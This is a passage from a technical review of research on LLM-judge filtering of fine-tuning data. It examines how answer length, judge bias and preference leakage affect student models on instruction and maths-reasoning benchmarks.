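Chen and colleagues compared their selection with random examples and with the full set, but not with a simple length rule such as keeping the 1,000 longest answers, so these comparisons don't isolate any effect of length.

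### Changes in the mix under later filters

A newer experiment with much stronger students had similar results. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) drew about 100,000 examples from each of two open fine-tuning collections, Tulu and SmolTalk. They kept about 80,000 with top-rated prompts and high-scoring answers. The share of information-seeking examples fell to 12%, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the filtered mixture scored 48.76% on HumanEval, compared with 50.61% and 52.44% for students trained on the two unfiltered samples.

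Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the filter had removed too many instruction-following examples. They relaxed the quality thresholds slightly to add 3,000 examples from the depleted categories, and the HumanEval score rose to 51.22%, again a difference of a few problems. On HumanEval+, a version with stricter tests, the filtered mixture had already beaten the Tulu sample, and the extra examples raised the score by only 0.01 points. They also don't describe coding as one of the depleted categories, so the result doesn't show that a student needs a certain share of coding examples.

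Filters that grade only code cannot change the share of code in the training data, so experiments with them isolate the effect of which programs are kept. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B graded Python programs from 0 to 10 on criteria such as readability and naming. Removing programs that scored below 6 improved HumanEval results by less than one point over a filter that used an automatic code checker. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) also reports minimal gains on HumanEval from a model-based code filter, but a larger gain on MBPP, a set of more basic programming tasks. Both experiments concern pretraining, which uses far more code than AlpaGasus did.

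The strongest evidence that a changed mix can affect a model also comes from pretraining. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats and measured how the FineWeb-Edu filter changed the proportions. They then built a training set with the filtered proportions but chose the pages within each group at random. If the filter worked only by finding better pages of each kind, a model trained on this set would do no better than one trained on unfiltered data.

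Copying the filter's proportions recovered 84% of its benefit. Models with one billion parameters averaged 51.6% on nine tasks after training on unfiltered data, 53.8% with the copied proportions and 54.2% with the filter itself. Copying recovered only 35% of the benefit of another filter, DCLM-fasttext, which selects text similar to a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The share of a filter's effect that comes from the mix therefore varies greatly between filters.

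FineWeb-Edu's mix also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.5% on unfiltered data to 56.0%. When Wettig and colleagues set the proportions themselves and used the filter only to choose pages within each group, HellaSwag rose to 62.5% and the average to 56.2%. They had chosen those proportions partly to do well on HellaSwag, so some of that gain was to be expected, but the average over the seven tasks they had not optimised for also rose.

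## What models learn from longer answers in general instruction data

Models fine-tuned on long answers write longer answers, and LLM judges usually prefer the result. People also preferred it in the main human comparison, but tests without a judge show a smaller advantage or none. Most of these experiments select examples directly by length, so they can show how long answers affect the trained model, but not whether a biased judge would have selected the same examples.

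### The 1,000 longest answers

*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared selecting training examples by length with the AlpaGasus filter, which selects them by GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model separately on all 52,002 Alpaca examples, on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest, and on LIMA, which consists of 1,000 examples that other researchers had picked from online forums or written themselves. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions, judging each pair in both orders.

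The model trained on the longest answers beat all three models it was compared with. Against the model trained on LIMA, it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%, even though nobody had checked the quality of its training examples. It also won when Google's PaLM 2 was the judge. A model trained on the 9,000 longest answers also beat one trained on AlpaGasus's own selection of about 9,000, so the result doesn't depend on cutting the filtered set down to 1,000.

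Grading answers one at a time, GPT-3.5 gave most of the 1,000 longest a score of only 3.5, while about three-quarters of the pool scored at least 4.0. Even a loose cut-off would therefore have removed most of the longest answers and produced a very different training set from one selected by length. These scores don't rule out a preference for length in the rest of the pool, because the 1,000 longest answers are only the top 2% and may include many rambling ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may favour length when it compares two answers but use other criteria when it grades one.

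The table shows the average length of each student's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, in characters, with the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in brackets.

| Training set | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 (2.74%) | 450 (3.42%) | 556 (3.90%) |
| 1,000 highest-scoring | 745 (2.69%) | 502 (4.91%) | 540 (4.87%) |
| LIMA | 1,360 (2.74%) | 1,197 (6.76%) | 1,097 (5.64%) |
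| 1,000 longest | 1,810 (3.16%) | 937 (7.13%) | 1,104 (4.80%) |

Students trained on Alpaca's longest answers wrote two to three times as much as those trained on all of Alpaca, but output length did not rise in proportion to the length of the training answers. LIMA's answers are more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones, yet in two of the three cases the LIMA students wrote about as much as the students trained on Alpaca's longest answers, or less. Zhao and colleagues also trained a student on the 1,000 longest answers in Evol-Instruct, a set of more complex instructions. Those answers are more than twice as long as LIMA's, but the student's answers were only 28.9% longer than the LIMA student's.

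The win rates favor training on the longest answers less clearly than the direct comparisons do. With Llama 2 7B, the student trained on the longest answers beat the one trained on all of Alpaca by the equivalent of about three of the benchmark's 805 instructions. With Llama 2 13B, the longest-answer student wrote twice as much as the student trained on the highest-scoring answers but had almost the same win rate. The 13B longest-answer student also lost to the LIMA student on this benchmark and in direct comparisons.

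### Comparisons at equal length

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 might have preferred the student trained on the longest examples simply because it wrote more. To test this, Zhao and colleagues first prevented the Llama 2 7B students trained on all of Alpaca and on the highest-scoring examples from ending an answer within the first 150 tokens. These students' answers were then about as long as those of the student trained on the longest examples, but both judges still preferred the latter. The test is somewhat unfair to the other students, because a model that has to continue after finishing its answer often rambles.

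A second test, using Mistral students, changed the prompts instead. When asked for a set number of paragraphs, the full-Alpaca student averaged 197 tokens, slightly more than the 184 of the student trained on the longest answers. The student trained on the highest-scoring answers averaged 143 tokens when given the same request. For that comparison, the researchers asked the longest-answers student to use as few words as possible, and it averaged 158. The longest-answers student won both comparisons with both judges. This is better evidence that the preference did not depend only on total length, although a student trained on short answers may have had little practice writing several paragraphs.

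The researchers also raised their best student model's output limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Its average answer became 38% longer, but its win rate hardly changed. This is little evidence about length in general, because the extra text came only from answers that the lower limit had cut off.

Rewriting the training answers had a much larger effect than making the outputs longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo revised the 1,000 longest answers to improve their structure, style and level of detail. Training on the revised answers raised the Llama 2 7B student's win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its average answer became slightly shorter. Length therefore doesn't explain the gain in GPT-4's judgments, but better content may not explain it either. The rewriting prompt included a suggestion to add bullet points, and judges often favour formatted answers.

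Human raters provide the best evidence that the students had improved. Zhao and colleagues collected 425 preferences on 100 instructions, after telling the raters to ignore length and an engaging tone. The student trained on the longest answers had a win rate of 71.0% against the student trained on all of Alpaca. The Alpaca student writes very short answers, so the raters may have been preferring answers with enough detail. The raters didn't compare the longest answers with the highest-scoring ones, which would have been more informative about the filter.

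On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, which need no judge, the longest examples lose nearly all their advantage over the highest-scoring ones. Training on the 1,000 longest or the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised Llama 2 7B's average score by about one point, from 53.1%. Training on LIMA raised it to 55.9%, although GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest answers. These tests don't measure how well a model writes, so the results don't contradict the human preferences, but they suggest that a large gain in judged quality can come with little gain in accuracy.

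### Other differences between long and short examples

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar experiment on Alpaca, WizardLM and Dolly. Students based on Llama 2 7B learned from the longest answers, the answers ChatGPT had scored highest, a diverse selection, or a random one. GPT-4 compared them, and Shen summarised the results as

winning score = 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons

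A score of 1 means that the two students did equally well. The students trained on the longest answers scored between 1.06 and 1.41 against those trained on the highest-scoring ones. The advantage was smallest on WizardLM, where training on the 1,000 longest answers also worked less well than training on the full dataset. Students trained on the shortest answers did very badly on every dataset, scoring between 0.15 and 0.21 against those trained on the full datasets. Training a general assistant only on very short answers therefore works poorly.

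Shen then checked whether GPT-4's preference for detail was justified. On one test set, the model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers beat the model trained on all of Alpaca 151 times, tied 36 times and lost 65 times. Shen read 50 of the wins along with GPT-4's explanations. In 33, both answers followed the instruction about equally well, and GPT-4 preferred the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In four, GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed.

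This suggests that most of the preference was reasonable. However, there was only one annotator, who had already seen GPT-4's reasons and was testing their own method. The sample also contained only wins, so it can't show how often the longer answers lost unfairly.

Shen also removed "level of details" from the judging prompt and told GPT-4 to ignore length, and 94.17% of the verdicts stayed the same. This doesn't show that the verdicts were free of length bias, because Hou and colleagues found that such instructions changed few verdicts even for judges with a strong length preference.

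Choosing by length also changes the kinds of task in the training set. Among the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples, the verbs "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" accounted for 70% of the instructions. Training on these examples gives a student model far more open-ended writing tasks, which are also common among the test prompts. Part of the student's advantage may therefore come from the tasks rather than the length of the answers. Separating the two effects would require comparing long and short answers to the same instructions.

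Even so, Shen's student did not lose accuracy on tasks with short answers. It averaged 49.90% over seven benchmarks that don't need long text, compared with 48.11% for a student trained on the highest-scoring examples and 47.90% for one trained on random examples. Nearly half of its lead over the student trained on the highest-scoring examples came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH.

Training on only the longest answers in a dataset can leave a model worse at following precise instructions than training on the full dataset. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. A Llama 2 13B model trained on all of Alpaca followed every instruction in 36.23% of prompts, compared with 19.41% for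 one trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers.

Much of this gap comes from using fewer examples, since the best of the six selections of 1,000 reached only 26.80%. But choosing the longest answers was also a poor selection method. When Yang and colleagues compared six methods on Alpaca and WizardLM, with up to 5,000 examples, it gave the lowest result in five of six comparisons. With the smaller Llama 2 7B and 1,000 examples, it did about as well as the other methods.

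Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a student trained on the 5,000 longest WizardLM answers won 5.86% of comparisons, while a student trained on examples chosen to differ from one another won 4.91%. After the benchmark's statistical correction for length, the second student had the higher win rate, 9.55% to 7.04%.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless support the idea that longer answers contain more to learn. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Across Alpaca texts, the number of active features correlated with length at 0.92. Some of this correlation is almost automatic, because a longer text has more chances to activate a feature. The count also doesn't distinguish useful information from digressions. It therefore shows that longer texts are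 more varied, but not that a student model learns more from them.

Which dataset does better also depends on the training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA and on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers under 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. Some combinations consistently favoured the longest answers on three test sets, and others consistently favoured LIMA. At the settings that worked best for both datasets, the longest answers were arguably still ahead. The original result therefore still holds, but a single comparison between two small training sets is weak evidence about which is better.

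### Answer length relative to prompt length

Necula and colleagues ask a slightly different question, whether it helps to spend more of a fixed training budget on answers and less on prompts. They compared four simple measures of an example. One was total length, counting both prompt and answer. Another was

response ratio = answer tokens / prompt tokens

The other two measures were the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, and the rarity of the answer's words. For each of the four measures, the researchers divided the examples into low, middle and high bins with about the same total number of tokens. They trained a separate student on each bin, using two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 training runs.

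The response ratio was the most reliable measure of an example's usefulness. Students trained on the high-ratio bin had lower perplexity on held-out examples, meaning they predicted the reference answers better. The similarity measure worked well on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN its middle bin did best. That bin contained about half of the high-ratio examples, and it lost its advantage when the researchers removed them. Removing the examples with the most similar prompts and answers hardly changed the results for the response ratio.

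An example can have a high response ratio and still be short. A 20-token answer to a 10-token prompt has a ratio of 2 and a total length of 30 tokens, while a 100-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has a ratio of 0.1 and a total length of 1,100. In FLAN, 85.5% of the highest-ratio examples fell into the bin with the shortest total length, and 4.5% into the longest.

The answers in the high-ratio bins were also fairly short, with a median of 9 tokens in Natural Instructions, compared with 1 in the other bins, and 24.5 in FLAN, compared with 3. Many low-ratio examples ask for a label, such as whether a review is positive, while a high-ratio example might ask the student to write the review. This is evidence for training on tasks that need more than a word or two, but not for padding a 100-word answer to 300 words.

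A simple explanation is that SFT trains the model only on answer tokens, so a bin with more of them provides more to learn from at the same total length. Going by the medians, the answer makes up about 36% of a typical high-ratio FLAN example and about 3% of one in the other bins. A student model could benefit from that difference even if the answers were no better.

Necula and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one random seed, 10% samples of the training data and models of similar size, and that they studied only the early stage of fine-tuning. The perplexity results also don't clearly carry over to judged quality. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the students' answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length. The high-ratio bin scored near the top in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the differences were small and the bins' confidence intervals overlapped heavily,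 so the scores don't establish that its students wrote better answers.

Average length is a weaker predictor of performance across whole datasets. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) reports only a modest correlation between a dataset's mean length in tokens and the student's performance. The base model's perplexity on the data was a better predictor, and datasets with lower perplexity gave larger gains. OpenDataArena's correlation of 0.81 between answer length and maths performance is therefore unlikely to hold for instruction data in general.

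### Fine-tuning on biased answers with high scores

The experiments so far select data by length or by the ratio of answer to prompt. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* tests something closer to a biased filter by training a student model on answers that scored highly despite a deliberate bias.

The researchers started with 50 questions whose ordinary, "clean" answers had received good scores from GPT-4o. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to introduce a bias, trying again until it scored the new version at least 9 out of 10. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10, 30 or 50 answers of one kind. GPT-4o and JudgeLM, a smaller model trained to grade, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 92 other questions.

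| Training answers | GPT-4o's average score | JudgeLM's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 biased | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 30 clean | 8.83 | 8.30 |
| 30 biased | 8.37 | 8.43 |
| 50 clean | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased | 8.46 | 8.57 |

In GPT-4o's scoring, the biased answers improved the student much less than the clean ones. Training on 30 biased examples raised its score from 8.06 to 8.37, while training on 30 clean examples raised it to 8.83. JudgeLM's scores were higher for the student trained on biased answers at every training-set size. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* suggests that JudgeLM may give higher scores for some of the stylistic features in the biased data, such as longer explanations.

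The result is limited evidence about length. The researchers created 11 kinds of biased answer, and only four mainly concern style or presentation: richer content, greater length, visible step-by-step reasoning and emotional tone. The others include factual errors, irrelevant details, references to authority or popular opinion, and cues about gender or identity. The training set contained one high-scoring biased answer per question, but the researchers don't report how many came from each category, and a few answers with factual errors could do more harm than many padded ones.

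It is also unclear whether the student reproduced the biases. The researchers write that it learned to emulate them, but they don't report the length of its answers or count any of the injected features. Its lower score from GPT-4o could come from copied biases or from less useful training examples.

The advantage of clean answers was not consistent either. When the researchers mixed 50 clean or biased answers with 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, GPT-4o scored the student trained on biased answers slightly higher, 8.79 against 8.74. When the students were trained without the Alpaca examples, both judges gave the one trained on 50 clean answers higher scores than the one trained on 50 biased answers on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. That agreement is the strongest sign that biased answers do real harm. But both benchmarks have answer keys, so the share of correct answers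 would have been more convincing than judge scores.

### One judge for selection and evaluation

The disagreement between GPT-4o and JudgeLM illustrates a general problem with using the same judge to choose training data and evaluate the student. A judge that favours length can select longer training answers and then give the student a higher score for writing longer answers, even if those answers have not improved.

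The simple model from the previous section shows how much of a gain could come from bias. There, a judge's score was aQ + bL plus noise, where Q is quality and L is length. Suppose that filtering shifts average quality by ΔQ and average length by ΔL, and that the student's answers shift by the same amounts. The same judge would then measure a gain of

a × ΔQ + b × ΔL

For the judge that mostly responded to quality, the total improvement is 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.44, or about 0.57, and length bias accounts for 5% of it. For the judge that mostly responded to length, it is 0.15 × 0.36 + 0.24 × 0.44, or about 0.16, and length bias accounts for about two-thirds. Both developers would see their student improve, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real, because each judge's score gives only the sum.

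Real students copy their training data less exactly than this, but they do copy its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers. A small classifier correctly identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance.

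Li and colleagues then tested whether a judge favours the student trained on its own answers. For two students i and j, each paired with the model that wrote its training data, they calculated

leakage = ½ × [ (Wᵢᵢ − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ + (Wⱼⱼ − Aⱼ)/Aⱼ ]

Wᵢᵢ is student i's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and Aᵢ is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. If each student won 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, the leakage would be 20%. For students based on Mistral 7B, the leakage averaged 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama.

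Style and formatting accounted for part of this leakage. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the students' answers to neutralise their style while keeping the content, and leakage between the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so a judge can favour a familiar style without identifying its source.

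In these experiments the judge had written the training answers, whereas a filter only chooses among answers written by other models or people. In a test closer to filtering, each judge chose the better of two existing answers to a prompt, and a student was trained on those choices with DPO. Leakage averaged only 5.2%. This suggests that choosing answers passes on less of a judge's preferences than writing them, although DPO also differs from SFT as a training method. Li and colleagues did not test ordinary fine-tuning on answers that had passed a score cut-off.

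A different judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's biases. Leakage was still 8.9% when the evaluator was another recent model from the same family as the teacher, and even unrelated judges may all favour longer answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses the same circularity in search systems, recommends human annotators as an independent check. Tests with fixed answers are another option, though they can miss improvements in how clearly a model explains its answers.

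Newer training data also shows why an independent measure matters. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), students trained by ordinary SFT on long reasoning monologues closely matched the data's length and tone. Of all the models compared, they wrote the longest answers and were substantially the least accurate. A judge that rewarded thorough-looking answers could have missed the drop in accuracy, and if the same judge had also selected the data, its scores might have shown an improvement.

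## What models learn from verbose, compact and judge-filtered reasoning

A program can check the answers to maths problems, so researchers can measure what a student model has learned from reasoning data without using a judge. In the best-controlled test, the student learned more from compact worked solutions than from wordier ones. Filtering the data with a judge made no difference in one large maths experiment and did worse than random selection in another. It helped when the pool contained failed attempts, or when the judge could choose among many solutions to the same problem.

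### Two formats for the same questions

*OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares two formats for maths solutions. Llama 3.1 models normally use a verbose format, with headings such as "Step 1: Understand the constraints of the problem", and often restate the question before calculating. The researchers' compact format also shows the working, but has no headings and reaches the calculation sooner. In one example, the task is to count the ways to spread four identical darts over four identical boards. The verbose solution has four headed steps, two of which only describe the task and the plan. The compact solution states the condition, lists the five possibilities and counts them.

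Llama 3.1 405B wrote 64 solutions in each format to about 6,500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. When prompted with compact examples, it still used its usual format in 57% of solutions. When the researchers left out the markers that Llama uses to separate the turns of a chat, that share fell to 0.1%.

The verbose prompt produced 350,000 usable solutions and the compact one 268,000. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept the same number of solutions in both formats for each question q:

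N(q) = min( N_verbose(q), N_compact(q) )

This left about 260,000 solutions in each set, so neither format could benefit from more examples or easier questions.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set and tested it on 1,000 other MATH problems. Averaged over four training runs, the model scored 44.5% after training on the compact solutions, which averaged 237 tokens, and 40.6% after training on the verbose ones, which averaged 331. The 3.9-point gap is several times the reported variation. The paper calls the compact format 40% shorter, but its figures make it 28% shorter (or the verbose format 40% longer). Both training sets had the same number of solutions, so the model trained on verbose solutions scored lower despite seeing about 40% more answer text.

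The sets differed in more than length. The compact solutions came from a prompt with worked examples and the verbose ones from a prompt without any, which could have affected the mathematics as well as the style. The headings themselves could also have had an effect. In a second comparison from the same study, a student trained on the 405B model's solutions, which averaged 180 tokens, scored 37.9%, while one trained on an 8B model's solutions, which averaged 206 tokens, scored 30.1%. The shorter solutions were better here too, but mainly because a stronger model wrote them.

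"Compact" in this experiment means complete working with little padding, so the result doesn't support terse answers either. When preparing their data, Toshniwal and colleagues deleted solutions of fewer than 200 characters and split complicated arithmetic into smaller calculations. Even the numbered pencil solution, at about 155 characters, would have been deleted.

A judge that scored text higher for having headings and restatements would have favoured the worse of these two training sets. It is unclear whether real judges would do so, because the researchers did not have a judge score the two formats. Some of the newer reward models described earlier gave lower scores to lengthened maths solutions, so they might have scored the compact set higher.

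### Filtering for faulty reasoning

The same study tested whether filtering with a judge could improve the compact data. It started with 128,000 solutions that all had the right final answer. Some had reached it through faulty steps, and the filters were meant to remove those.

The judge was Llama 3.1 405B, the model that had written the solutions. It was given the expected answer and answered yes or no. Both of its prompts included an instruction to reject a solution with serious mistakes in the steps, even if the final answer was right, and neither mentioned length or level of detail. The experiment therefore tests filtering for errors, and a filter that grades style or general quality might have a different effect. The researchers also tried a reward model, Nemotron-4 340B, which rates answers from 0 to 4. They kept solutions rated at least 3 for helpfulness or, in a separate test, for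 correctness.

| Filter | Solutions kept | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 | 43.6% ± 1.7 |
| Judge, first prompt | 113,000 | 43.6% ± 0.1 |
| Judge, second prompt | 116,000 | 43.0% ± 0.8 |
| Reward model, helpfulness | 118,000 | 43.8% ± 0.4 |
| Reward model, correctness | 120,000 | 43.1% ± 0.4 |

None of the filters made a measurable difference. Either they removed the wrong solutions, or a few faulty solutions do the student little harm.

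There is some evidence for both. The researchers read 20 of the rejected solutions and found that about 60% were wrong. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 36% to 81%. If 60% is right, filtering with the first judge prompt removed about 6,000 sound solutions along with 9,000 faulty ones. One solution that the reward model rejected included a statement that the problem was too difficult to solve by hand, followed by the right number with no working. Another was a short, correct count of the factors of a number.

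The researchers tested how much harm bad solutions do by using solutions with wrong final answers in one set of experiments and attaching correct solutions to unrelated questions in another. With at least 256,000 examples, accuracy changed little or not at all when up to 20% were bad, and it held up even with 40% mismatched solutions. The judge had flagged at most 12% of its pool, so a perfect filter might not have helped much either, although that pool was only half the size at which the researchers saw this robustness.

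Filters removed far more of the 8B model's solutions, between 45% and 67% of 128,000. The student's accuracy nevertheless stayed between 28.1% and 30.5%, compared with 29.8% without a filter. The remaining solutions may have been better and made up for the smaller number, or the student may not have needed so many solutions to the same questions. Training on a random subset of the same size would have distinguished these explanations, but neither this experiment nor the one with the stronger model included that test.

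The variety of questions mattered much more than the removal of faulty solutions. With 256,000 solutions in both cases, a student trained on 1,000 different questions scored over 10 points lower than one trained on 6,500. A filter can therefore hurt the student's accuracy by removing every solution to some questions. Something like this seems to have happened when the researchers filtered new model-written questions that had no official answers. They generated 32 solutions to each question and took the most common answer as correct. Accuracy was 50.1% when they kept every question, 44.4% when they kept only those on which at least 16 solutions agreed, and 42.0% when they required 24 to agree. Solutions to hard questions agree less often, so the stricter rules probably left mostly easy ones. The training set also shrank from 381,000 examples to 160,000, which must account for part of the loss.

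### Hard questions and wordy answers

Answer length seems useful for choosing training questions. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for reasoning models, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 31,600 examples each time. Their best question filter for maths and science had GPT-4.1-mini answer every candidate question, then kept the questions that drew the longest answers. For programming, the best filter had GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. Compared with choosing questions at random, the best filter raised the average benchmark score by about 4 points for maths questions and 6 for programming questions.

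However, the student was trained on new answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after the questions were chosen, not on the GPT-4.1-mini answers whose length decided the selection. That length served only as a measure of how much work each question needed.

A simple model shows why this differs from choosing wordy answers. Suppose that the length of an answer a to a question q is

log length = D(q) + V(a)

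An answer's length depends on how much the question demands (D) and how long the answer is compared with a typical answer to the same question (V). When one model answers every question in its usual style, V varies relatively little, so the longest answers mostly belong to the most demanding questions. When a filter compares several answers to one question, D is the same for all of them, so the longest answer is the one with the highest V. Toshniwal and colleagues held the questions fixed and found that higher V made worse training data, which is compatible with Guha and colleagues' finding that selecting for D helped.

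In a typical filtering pool, with one answer per question from a variety of writers, question difficulty and answer wordiness both vary. A judge that favours long answers would select both harder questions and wordier answers. The harder questions could help the student while the wordier answers harm it, and the student's accuracy would show only the combined effect.

Guha and colleagues also tested filters on the answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers, and for each filter they drew 31,600 of the answers it allowed. One baseline was a random sample of the same size, a comparison that *OpenMathInstruct-2* lacked. The table shows the results of filtering answers to maths questions. Each column is an average over benchmarks in one subject.

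| Filter on maths answers | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 answers) | 65.6 | 15.2 | 46.4 |
| Random choice | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| Shortest answers | 63.7 | 14.8 | 46.7 |
| Removing non-English answers | 63.1 | 14.2 | 48.6 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 61.4 | 13.1 | 48.3 |
| Removing long paragraphs | 64.5 | 5.7 | 46.8 |

No filter beat random choice in maths. Training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave a maths score 3.4 points lower than training on randomly chosen answers, more than twice the standard error of the difference. Chance could produce one such gap among several comparisons, but the filter clearly gave no large benefit. It may have passed a larger share of answers to easy questions than to hard ones. Choosing the shortest answers made little difference.

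Removing answers with long paragraphs lowered the student's programming score from 14.9 to 5.7 in the table, but hardly changed its maths score. The filter was based only on the layout of maths answers, and it is not known why programming suffered. A developer who tested this student only on maths would have missed the drop.

Keeping the eight longest answers to each question was the best answer filter for science questions, which is some evidence that longer reasoning can help when the question is fixed. But training on all the answers did about as well in science, maths and programming, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15.3 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of similar size.

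### Smaller sets after filtering

Experiments that don't hold the size of the training set fixed are harder to interpret. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on 583,000 worked solutions whose final answers they had checked. The trained model averaged 55.2 on three benchmarks of visual and mathematical reasoning. Removing extremely short solutions lowered the average to 54.2. Filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3. The researchers estimated a question's difficulty from how often earlier attempts at it had succeeded.

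Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of variety among the answers. The smaller number of examples is part of the same explanation, because increasing the number of answers per question from one to eight had earlier raised the average from 50.5 to 55.2. The smaller number could also explain why a difficulty filter hurt here but helped for Guha and colleagues, who always filled the set up to 31,600 examples with other questions. Removing very short solutions lowered the result by one point, which hints that they were useful, but such a small difference is weak evidence without repeated runs.

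### One solution from 33

A judge has the best chance to help when it can compare many solutions to the same problem. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models each write three solutions to each of 5,000 maths problems. Every selection method then chose one of the 33 solutions to each problem, so all the training sets had the same problems and the same number of examples. The table shows each student's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

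| Solution chosen | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Longest | 71.4 | 27.3 | 45.4 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
| Highest log-probability | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Highest judge score | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Best fit to the student | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |

The judge's choices beat random ones for all five students, by an average of 4.6 points. Choosing the longest solution gained only 0.5 points on average. It helped Llama 3.1 8B a good deal, but the three smaller Qwen students did slightly worse than with random choices. Extra length therefore did not generally help small students, and a preference for length cannot explain why the judge's choices worked. Some of the judge's advantage may have come from avoiding wrong solutions, since the 11 models differed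 in how often they were right.

Judge scores were much less useful for choosing which model should write the training data. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues took 200 solutions from each of six models and ranked the models by average judge score. The judge put Qwen3-235B-Thinking first, which also wrote the longest solutions. As a teacher, it came fourth or fifth of the six for every student. Across all 11 models, the judge's average score predicted a student's accuracy about as well as average length did, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.53. The published correlations omit the sign, so they don't show whether longer solutions went with better or worse students. One case doesn't prove that the judge ranked this model first because of length, but it is a reason for caution when filtering a pool of answers from several writers, because the filter may select answers by who wrote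 them more than by their quality.

The best method in the table needs no judge. It uses the student itself, before fine-tuning, to find solutions that are surprising but still plausible to it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives it. Its rank is 1 if it is the student's most likely next token, 2 if it is the second most likely, and so on. The score for a solution, called the rank-surprisal ratio, is

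RSR = Σₖ min(rankₖ, 100) / Σₖ surprisalₖ

where k runs over the tokens of the solution and lower values are better. To see how it works, take single tokens. If the student gives a token a probability of 80% and ranks it first, the ratio is 1/0.22, or about 4.5. The token is familiar, so there is little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 10% in second place has a ratio of 2/2.30, or 0.9. The student did not expect it but considered it a good candidate. A token with a probability of 0.1% in 60th place has a ratio of 60/6.91, or 8.7, and is probably too foreign to be useful.

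Choosing the solution with the highest average log-probability, by contrast, selects only for familiar text. That method beat random choice by about one point on average, though step length confounding may have weakened it. The rank-surprisal ratio beat random choice by 7.3 points. It could also favor certain forms of solution, and the accuracy figures would not show this.

### A judge against known measurements

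*Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-aware Rejection Sampling* (Hyun, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested similar choices on an engineering task. The model reads the recipe for a light-emitting device and predicts the device's efficiency as a percentage. Laboratory measurements give the true value. Qwen3 235B wrote up to 12 solutions for each of 10,000 recipes. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on the selected solutions and tested it on 1,000 other recipes. DeepSeek-R1 was the judge.

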